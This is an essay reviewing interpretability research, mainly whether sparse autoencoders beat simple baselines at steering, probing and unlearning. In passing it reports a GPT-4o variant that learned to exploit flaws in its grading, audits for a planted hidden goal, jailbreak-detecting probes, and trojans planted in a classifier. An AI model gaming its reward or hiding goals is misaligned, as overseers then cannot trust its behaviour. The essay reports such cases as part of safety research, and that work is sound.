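In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced a new form of radiation that he called N-rays. He detected them by watching for a slight brightening of a faint spark or a glowing screen in a dark room. Dozens of other researchers, most of them in France, saw the effect too. Blondlot spread the rays out with an aluminium prism and measured a spectrum of distinct wavelengths. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and ran a control by secretly removing the prism in the dark. The observers still reported the same spectrum, so the prism could not have been producing it.

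In other cases the pattern is real but the researchers misunderstand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its main transistors while it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour and each transistor as a neuron.

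| Method | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that stopped only one of the three games | Transistors do simple, general jobs such as addition, and none belongs to a game |
| Plotting a transistor's activity against screen brightness | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightness levels | The five examples had no direct role in setting the brightness |
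| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling brain waves, different in each region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Several real influences | The method also missed a real influence of one part, the accumulator, on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

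Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods reveal structure but don't produce anything like an engineering student's understanding. They warned against generalising too freely from chips to brains. They had studied only the start-up of three games, and thought disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Even so, they saw little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains, and recommended first trying methods on systems with known answers.

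The patterns in the table were intricate, repeatable and produced by the chip, so they would have passed Olah and Jermyn's test for a signal of structure. Repeating the experiment would not have exposed the mistake, and a task baseline might not have either. If the task had been to stop Donkey Kong from starting while leaving the other two games alone, disabling a "Donkey Kong transistor" would have worked perfectly. A better check would have been to predict what disabling the same transistor does to a fourth game, since Jonas and Kording thought the result was unlikely to carry over.

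### Who picks the examples?

People who draw historical comparisons already know how their cases turned out: Leeuwenhoek is famous because he was right, and N-rays are famous because they were an embarrassment. Estimating how often apparently useless observations prove useful would require a list of all those made in a given period, including the many that led nowhere, and none of the people making the comparison offers one. The delays also vary so much that an advocate can find a case to support almost any degree of patience. Microbiology took nearly two centuries to become useful in surgery, while chemists were using spectral lines before anyone could explain them.

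The philosopher Joseph Pitt complained more generally that someone who uses a case to illustrate a principle may have chosen it because it fits, and that someone who starts from a single case has no good grounds for generalising. *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* answers that cases can still show how scientists support a claim, for example by using independent methods from different disciplines to correct one another's biases.

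Leeuwenhoek and Blondlot both had respectable witnesses, and in both cases some competent people looked and saw nothing, so neither fact was enough to tell a real discovery from an imaginary one. Changing the conditions was more revealing. Hooke saw animals after he left the pepper in water for longer, as expected of things that breed, whereas the reported N-ray spectrum stayed the same when Wood removed the prism that supposedly produced it.

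### Easier to check, and sooner out of date

Networks are easier to observe and experiment on than microbes were, which weakens the case for patience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly, and intervene at any point in the computation. Hooke had to build an instrument, guess at a method that Leeuwenhoek kept secret, and wait for the animals to breed. A researcher who doubts a claim about an open model can download the same weights and run the same prompts.

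Casadevall and Fang's defence of description depends partly on this difference. They point out that astronomers cannot alter a star to see what happens, and they accept that a field can demand more of its researchers once it becomes experimental. By that standard, interpretability has been experimental from the start. Its concepts may be as unsettled as those of early biology, but that does not excuse skipping an intervention or a control.

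Easy access does not guarantee understanding, though. Jonas and Kording could record and disable every transistor they studied, and their methods still gave misleading results. Quick experiments also let researchers look at thousands of patterns in an afternoon, which makes them more likely to find a striking one that arose by chance. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the weights of a company's most capable models, so for those models they are closer to the position of the Royal Society before Hooke's third attempt.

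The other difference is how long the object of study lasts. Lane describes how the microbiologist Clifford Dobell recognised many of the species in Leeuwenhoek's letters when he read them some 250 years later. Robertson has photographed the same kinds of creature in water from around Delft, using copies of Leeuwenhoek's microscopes. AI companies replace their models within months or a few years, so a description of one model's features may be out of date before anyone finds a use for it. Even a 28-year delay, let alone one of two centuries, would be far too long.

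A general description is more likely to remain useful after the model it was based on is replaced. Researchers have found induction heads, the components of the induction circuit, in language models of many sizes, so that finding still applies beyond the models in which they first saw it. A catalogue of the features in one layer of one model may not apply to later models. Tools are also affected, because a company that replaces its model has to retrain its probes and compare them with the alternatives again. Researchers can reduce the risk for both descriptions and tools by repeating the work on a second model before publishing.

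## How did sparse autoencoders fare against simple methods?

Both sides of the argument about baselines cite sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers began training SAEs on language models in earnest in 2023 and had released at least eight designs by the end of 2024. Large comparisons with simple methods came only in 2025, and SAEs mostly did worse. They have since narrowed the gap somewhat. Nearly all the comparisons used tasks in which researchers knew in advance what they were looking for.

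### What an SAE is trained to do

For each token, an SAE turns the model's activations x into a much longer list of feature activations z, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the original activations from it:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets low values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model that appears in most of the comparisons, computes 3,584 activations per token, while its SAEs have between about 16,000 and a million features. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make this quantity as small as possible:

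loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Some designs penalise the number of active features instead. The idea behind sparsity, as Peng, Movva and colleagues explain in *Position* (2025), is that a large collection of texts may touch on a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence contains only a few.

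Neither term in the training loss measures performance on a task. Suppose that harmful intent accounts for 0.1% of the variation in a model's activations. Leaving it out adds very little to an SAE's reconstruction error and avoids the penalty for an extra active feature, so training may well produce an SAE without it, even though a safety team would care about that 0.1% more than the rest.

An SAE can also have a low loss without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. No one knows the true features of a real language model, so several teams tested SAEs on practical tasks instead.

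### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and concept detection on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. For every concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses. Most of the rival methods learned from these examples. The SAE had already been trained on unlabelled text, so the researchers only had to pick the feature whose label matched the concept.

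To test steering, the researchers gave the model everyday instructions while pushing it towards the concept. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for making the model write incoherently about bridges.

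The simplest competing method that worked on activations was difference-in-means, which finds a direction by averaging the activations for examples with the concept and subtracting the average for those without it. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own new method, learns one direction for both detecting and steering. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. The results below are averaged over the four layers.

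| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) | Steering win rate against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
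| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested | not tested |

SAEs did badly, but not every simple method beat them. The direction from a linear probe was excellent for detection but worse than the SAE for steering. Difference-in-means steered better than the SAE in only a modest majority of comparisons.

The detection results also suggest that the features' labels were a large part of the problem. When the researchers chose a feature using the labelled examples, instead of taking the one whose label matched the concept, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words. However, choosing features this way did not improve steering.

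Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the SAEs' own feature labels, which an automated system had written. They acknowledge that these labels often described single words and missed more abstract ideas, and they attribute the SAEs' poor performance at least partly to this.

### Choosing better features

The first detailed reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), addressed which features to steer with. It distinguished features that track a model's input from features that affect its output. One feature in Gemma was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had little effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. Steering with a feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

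To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction should promote. They then gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," amplified the feature, and measured how far this raised the highest-ranked of those tokens. This "output score" takes one run per feature and needs no labelled data. They dropped features with low output scores and repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B.

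| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The improvement is large, but filtering accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 when Arad and colleagues reran the original test without filtering out any features. They suggest that this happened because they had drawn different instructions or because the language model acting as judge was unstable. If rerunning a test can more than double a score, small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

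Filtering also removes concepts from the test along with their features. In a random sample of Gemma features, even a much looser cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The filtered score therefore averages over only the concepts for which the SAE has a good steering feature, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that it was removed.

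The output score did worse in a later comparison on a smaller model. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a different filter, in which a language model judges each feature from descriptions of both what activates it and what it does to the output. On Gemma-2-2B, this filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, across different shares of features retained. Those figures imply that filtering by output score was about 6% worse than not filtering.

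Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they predicted that a post had the tag whenever the feature was active on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. They scored each feature-tag pair by how well these predictions matched the real tags, discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the best 50 pairs for each forum.

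They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the chosen features. In several cases the scores were level with the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still scored higher. The method also worked on a layer they had not used to develop it. In one example, they amplified an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model replied "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking, a response that scored 1.5 out of 2.

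Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA is indirect, because they took LoRA's score from the earlier benchmark instead of running it on their own topics. Those topics may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the earlier benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that on the concept rating alone, SAE features came close to prompting, whereas features with the old labels had not. This is reasonable evidence that better labels helped, but it doesn't establish that SAEs and LoRA would tie on the same concepts. The two also present tuning the steering strength separately for each feature as a change from the earlier test, although Wu and colleagues describe tuning it for every concept too.

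The judge also made mistakes. With an "ornithology" feature amplified, the model retold Walt Disney's life as that of a mousey-looking bird, yet the judge scored the response zero on whether it included the concept. A more serious limitation is that Jørgensen and Hansen could not get good steering from the SAEs for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The two replies partly disagree about the remedy. Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference, whereas the score was central to Arad and colleagues' method. Both still found that the choice of feature matters, as did *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), which reports that taking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best choice.

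Choosing a steering strength also takes work, because researchers usually have to try several for each feature. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the strength from the SAE's weights. How crowded a feature's direction was by similar ones partly predicted the strength it needed, with rank correlations as strong as −0.546. On Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether a feature could steer the model at all, but not how much strength it needed if it could.

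By late 2026, well-chosen SAE features could perform nearly as well as light fine-tuning on Gemma-2-9B, but none of these comparisons showed them matching prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because companies train their models to follow instructions. That objection matters to someone judging SAEs as a scientific instrument, but not to a developer who wants a model to talk about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in products than in research, where researchers can use it to check whether a feature's label is correct.

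### Detecting a property

Probing was another task where SAEs might help. An ordinary probe weighs thousands of activations and can learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful SAE features might be less prone to this, particularly when data is scarce or unreliable.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against simple methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. To build each SAE probe, they trained a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly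 on the model's activations.

The researchers imagined a practitioner who uses separate validation data to pick the best method for each task, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the results. Trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have made the SAEs look better than they were. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result would have been slightly worse than without SAE probes.

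The harder conditions did not change the outcome:

- With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average.
- The same was true when one class made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples.
- When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random, an SAE probe was no better than logistic regression. They compared these two directly, because the validation labels were corrupted too.
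- On eight tasks where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, the SAE probe often did worse.

One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, automatically described as representing mentions of living rooms, achieved an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The task comparison therefore also corrected the feature's description by showing that it was at least partly a detector of English words.

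Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why. The Anthropic probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues' probes read only the last token. When they switched to the highest value, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline combine information from the whole prompt by learning which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had worked hard on the baseline.

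They also compared the eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on the probing tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant. They do not rule out that more work on SAE probes could change the result. They mention another team whose modified SAE probes beat baselines on safety datasets, though those baselines read only one token.

At about the same time, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a narrower test. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, a capability the team wanted for safety work. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick the model into complying. The researchers also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. The training set had 4,046 examples. A further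 3,850 examples came from different collections and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

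Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored lower in AUROC than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that helped the probes generalise, which its training objective allows.

The linear probe's near-perfect score may not be typical. Wang and colleagues' harm probes also did very well on familiar prompts, but missed most HarmBench prompts. Smith and colleagues trained their probes on HarmBench plus jailbreaks and disguised requests, which may have taught the probes something more general. AUROC is also a more lenient measure, because it doesn't depend on the threshold a probe uses to separate safe prompts from harmful ones.

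The team found its result hard to interpret. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe. Or the SAEs might have missed directions that a better one would find. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer confident that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They did not conclude that SAEs were useless, but they made SAE research a lower priority because of this result and the negative results on steering, probing and unlearning. They would not have done so because of this result alone.

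### Removing knowledge

The first results were on unlearning. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget dangerous biology. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics and, for each model, kept only those it answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. This left 172 questions for the older model.

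The first test used one feature that was active on text about evolution and natural selection, and one question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect. Setting it to about −20 whenever it became active made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one with over 99% confidence. This worked for 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices and did little damage elsewhere.

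Making a model forget a whole subject took more features and did more damage. Farrell and colleagues compared their SAE method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. The two methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge, but the SAE method did more harm to answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography, and less to predictions of ordinary web text. One model treated with RMU also behaved oddly, choosing option A on 62% of questions.

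As a control, the researchers still used the biology features to decide when to intervene, but pushed the model in the directions of randomly chosen features. This worked much less well on the newer model, so the biology directions mattered there. On the older model, random directions worked just as well as the biology ones, which suggests that any large push at the right moment would have been enough. A good unlearning score on the older model was therefore not evidence that the features' directions represented biology.

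Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs could compete with fine-tuning only if either SAE training or their intervention method changed substantially. Their method also leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, so it offers little protection once somebody can download them. Researchers have kept developing the approach, in papers such as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026). Smith and colleagues noted more encouraging results from unlearning in image generators.

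### Finding what nobody asked for

In all these tests, the researchers chose the target concept in advance, whether that was a bridge, a basketball player, harmful intent or dangerous biology. Peng and colleagues argue that this explains the results. In their view, SAEs do poorly when a task starts with a given concept but well when the task is to find concepts, such as those that predict that readers will click on a headline or those that a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

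The papers give plausible reasons why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost to simple methods. An SAE computes its features from the model's activations, so the features can't contain more information than the activations do, and a probe with enough labelled data can use the activations directly. Prompting works well for steering because developers train models to follow instructions. But someone has to supply the labels for a probe or name the concept for a prompt, and neither method produces a list of candidate concepts.

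The negative studies themselves contain some evidence for this. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They cleaned the data before running the comparison, so the winning linear probe had benefited from the SAE. They were not sure they would have noticed the flaw using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

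Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One feature led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a collection of sentences that people had labeled as grammatical or not. They asked three language models to vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single feature matched the majority more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall. They also noticed, from a feature active mainly on full stops, that machine-written texts in a second dataset tended to end with one.

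Logistic regression could also reveal both problems. In the second case, the researchers ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This weakens the claim that discovery needs an SAE. However, they tried logistic regression after the SAE had shown them the problems, so the result doesn't show whether someone using only the simple method would have found them. They also mention two advantages of SAEs: tools for labelling features already exist, and an SAE splits a difference between two datasets into several features, whereas a linear classifier blends them into one.

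Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after the results were known. Evidence that SAEs can discover things also doesn't show that they do it better than other methods. A fair test would give teams using different methods the same model or dataset, with a property unknown to all of them, and see which teams find it. Auditing games, in which researchers look for a planted goal, come closest to this. Adding more known concepts to a steering or probing benchmark would not show whether SAEs are better at discovery.

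## Were the years before those tests wasted?

People who say that interpretability researchers wasted years on untested methods often conflate several complaints. They may mean that a method failed, that researchers could have found this out sooner, or that too many people worked on it in the meantime. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a method can fail after a reasonable attempt, and a method that works can still attract more people than it needs.

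For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the period before the large comparisons lasted about a year and a half. It began in October 2023, when Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used an SAE to extract readable features from a one-layer language model.

### Google DeepMind's account of 2024

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took up SAEs because it hoped they would give a readable version of any activation, which would have made much of its other work easier. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. It now thinks it made significant tactical errors and would have moved much faster with proxy tasks. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether its original hope was realistic. Nanda gave much the same verdict on the first half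 of 2024 in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team did learn in that time that SAEs still worked when researchers scaled them up to frontier models, and that new designs lowered the reconstruction error. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Zero error would have been ideal but was never likely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later confirmed, in a test on artificial data, that a good reconstruction does not mean an SAE has found the right features.

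Smith and colleagues write that the team turned to tasks because, if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as telling whether a model is faking its good behaviour, they should already make something new possible. The team wanted a task that other people cared about, that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and where SAEs were likely to have an advantage. An SAE that fell slightly short of a well-built baseline would still have encouraged them if it did something clearly different. Even a failure would leave a test for future SAEs, as Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment did when it became part of the SAEBench benchmark.

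When the team lowered the priority of SAEs, it did not tell others to stop working on them. Smith and colleagues still recommended them for investigating puzzling behaviour in models, and said the team might return to them if somebody made real progress on the core problems. Some accounts have overstated the decision. In the newsletter version of *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly limits this to SAEs.

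### Did the method fail?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that the whole approach has failed, and they have a theory of why. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fits in a paragraph. Such an explanation has to leave out most of the unusual cases, and those are often the dangerous ones. They then go through the field's record:

- Researchers drew pictures of what individual neurons respond to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
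- Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a second set of sentences.
- Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- SAEs lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

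An article in AI Frontiers concludes that the returns from this work have been "roughly nonexistent". It recommends scaling the work down, though not ending it, and favors studying patterns of activity across many neurons at once.

Only the last item on their list describes a method losing to a task baseline. In the others, a control or new data showed that a claim about a network was wrong or applied more narrowly than it seemed. The list is therefore a good argument for checking descriptions more carefully before announcing them, but a weaker one for the strict baseline requirement. David Krueger, another long-standing sceptic, similarly thought that much early mechanistic work lacked rigour and amounted to "just-so stories". He adds that colleagues considered this criticism out of date once the series of articles that began with "Zoom In" appeared, and that he has noticed an improvement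 himself.

SAEs did fail to deliver what their developers had hoped for in detecting or steering towards concepts that somebody has already named. Google DeepMind's team gives one more example, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against awareness of being tested. SAEs did no better there than a simple difference in activations between two kinds of prompt, although in 2024 the team would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. One researcher objected that the probing experiments really tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few understandable concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs in particular. If that is right, the results count less against SAEs but cast doubt on a broader hope about interpretability.

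SAEs have a better record of finding things that nobody had asked about. The best-documented case is Obeso and Ferrando's discovery of features for what a model knows about. Steering with these features changed whether the model said it didn't know the answer. Many methods can find a vector that interferes with "I don't know" answers, but Google DeepMind's team found this result interesting because the researchers had found the features without searching for anything related to declining to answer. The team values the work mainly as evidence that SAEs are good for exploring, and less for what it revealed about why models make things up.

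Other discoveries that defenders cite need some qualification:

- Anthropic's researchers found signs that a model plans ahead, for instance by choosing a rhyme before it writes the line. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate a model's computation across layers instead of rebuilding the activations at one layer.
- In Anthropic's test with a planted hidden goal, SAEs helped researchers who had not been told the goal to find it. However, the researchers also had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Google DeepMind's team admires the study but doubts that this would work on a real case.
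- OpenAI's researchers examined a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was graded. Their main behavioural test rated it 0% misaligned, the same as the version they compared it with, but a feature they associated with a "toxic persona" was noticeably more active. If they have labelled that feature correctly, the SAE gave them a warning that the behavioural test did not.

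The record on circuits is harder to judge. Daniel Tan spent six months on mechanistic interpretability before leaving for more behavioural work, and explained the decision in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024). Tan had tried to trace circuits with SAEs and a related method, and came to think that existing SAEs might be too poor to reveal anything useful about circuits. A search for the circuit behind refusals in a small Gemma model also found little. Tan thought it "pretty damning" that the most interesting circuit anyone had found in a language model still dated from 2022.

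That circuit lets GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A year after Tan's essay, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the 2022 circuit with newer ones in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The 2022 circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and does not explain the model's other main components, the MLP layers. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

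Gao also says that the new circuits pass a somewhat harder test. Researchers check a circuit by fixing the activity of everything outside it at average values and seeing whether the model still behaves the same way. In the older work, they averaged over prompts of the same type, so the average could still carry information those prompts shared, such as the presence of two names. Gao's team averages over the model's general training text, which removes more of that information.

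The comparison is uneven, as Gao acknowledges, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model while Gao's team trained new ones designed to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. Until someone does that, the result shows that researchers can build small networks with much simpler circuits, but it is weaker evidence of how well they understand existing models. One reader of Gao's essay also doubted that such understanding could ever be complete, partly because some models compensate when researchers switch off a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component was doing.

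Even so, the improvement since 2022 counts against the claim that the approach has made no progress. Gao's team measured that improvement by the size and faithfulness of circuits, and neither circuit had to outperform a competing method on a practical task.

### Could researchers have found out sooner?

Some critics asked for practical tests well before the SAE comparisons. Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that interpretability researchers too often treated a hypothesis as a conclusion. If the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly look like dogs, that suggests the neuron detects dogs, but an engineer should want to see someone put the idea to use before believing it. Casper looked up all four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, and found that none connected its method to anything of practical value. With so few papers, this is more an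 illustration of his point than a survey of the field.

Before *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, Casper and colleagues had also shown that researchers could set a practical test that interpretability tools might fail. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, each a hidden trigger that makes the network misbehave. They then asked people to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test, using images that nine different methods had generated to reveal it. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than 50% of the time on average, and three of the four feature visualisation methods did poorly.

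In May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. All the predictions Casper had considered more likely than not came true, and none of the others did. For example, the paper did not show that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction it fulfilled and subtracted p points for each one it did not, where p was the predicted probability. A paper that met expectations would score about zero, and this one scored −0.74. Casper still thought the experiments were brilliant. A reader replied that it was important to learn whether SAEs work on large models, and that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but could not test this.

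Segerie (2023) had gone further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. For example, if Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, Segerie would expect ordinary prompting to have played the main part. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems for similar reasons. After Google DeepMind changed direction, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed it partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah.

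The sceptics deserve some credit for this, but anyone who doubts a whole field will be right about many of its failures. In a later review of the essay, Segerie admits to being surprised by how well SAEs worked and to having been overconfident about what they could not do. Segerie stands by the claim about usefulness, however, still unable to name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a realistic task. So Segerie had judged the practical value of the work better than its chances of finding features.

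Better evidence about timing comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, whose probes did not improve significantly with newer SAE designs. A team running the same test on a 2023 design would probably have got much the same answer. The baseline, logistic regression, was already decades old. The team would still have needed an SAE trained on a reasonably capable model, because nobody could expect the one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* to recognise a jailbreak. As a rough guess, Google DeepMind's team could have had its answer six months to a year earlier. Its own regrets about 2024 also suggest that it could have had the answer sooner.

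An early test could also have given the wrong answer. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues followed a post from a few months earlier, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they describe the later results as "substantially more negative". Anyone who stopped at the first comparison would have thought better of SAEs than the evidence justified. The positive results that others had published by February 2025 were open to the same doubt. Researchers had used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, to find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming). Kantamneni and colleagues point out that each study examined a single example, and that some had more rigorous baselines than others. If journals had required papers to beat a baseline in 2023, they might well have received more papers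 like these, with baselines that were easy to beat.

Earlier tests could also have led researchers to give up too soon. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. A team whose method failed the test in 2023 would have found it even harder.

How much an earlier demand for baselines would have harmed research depends on what happened to methods that failed to beat them. If Google DeepMind's team had run a probing test in early 2024 and continued with whatever still looked promising, it would have lost a few weeks. If funders and journals had refused to support SAEs until they beat the baselines, there might have been no SAEs on capable models for Obeso and Ferrando to search. This would have hindered the critics too, because Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues ran their comparisons on SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained and released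 during 2024. The evidence therefore supports the complaint that the tests came late, but not the idea that SAEs should have had to pass them before anyone developed the method further.

### Did too many people work on it?

Segerie gives the only figures on crowding. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie worried that newcomers were choosing the subject because it suited people with a mathematics background, without asking how it would reduce risk.

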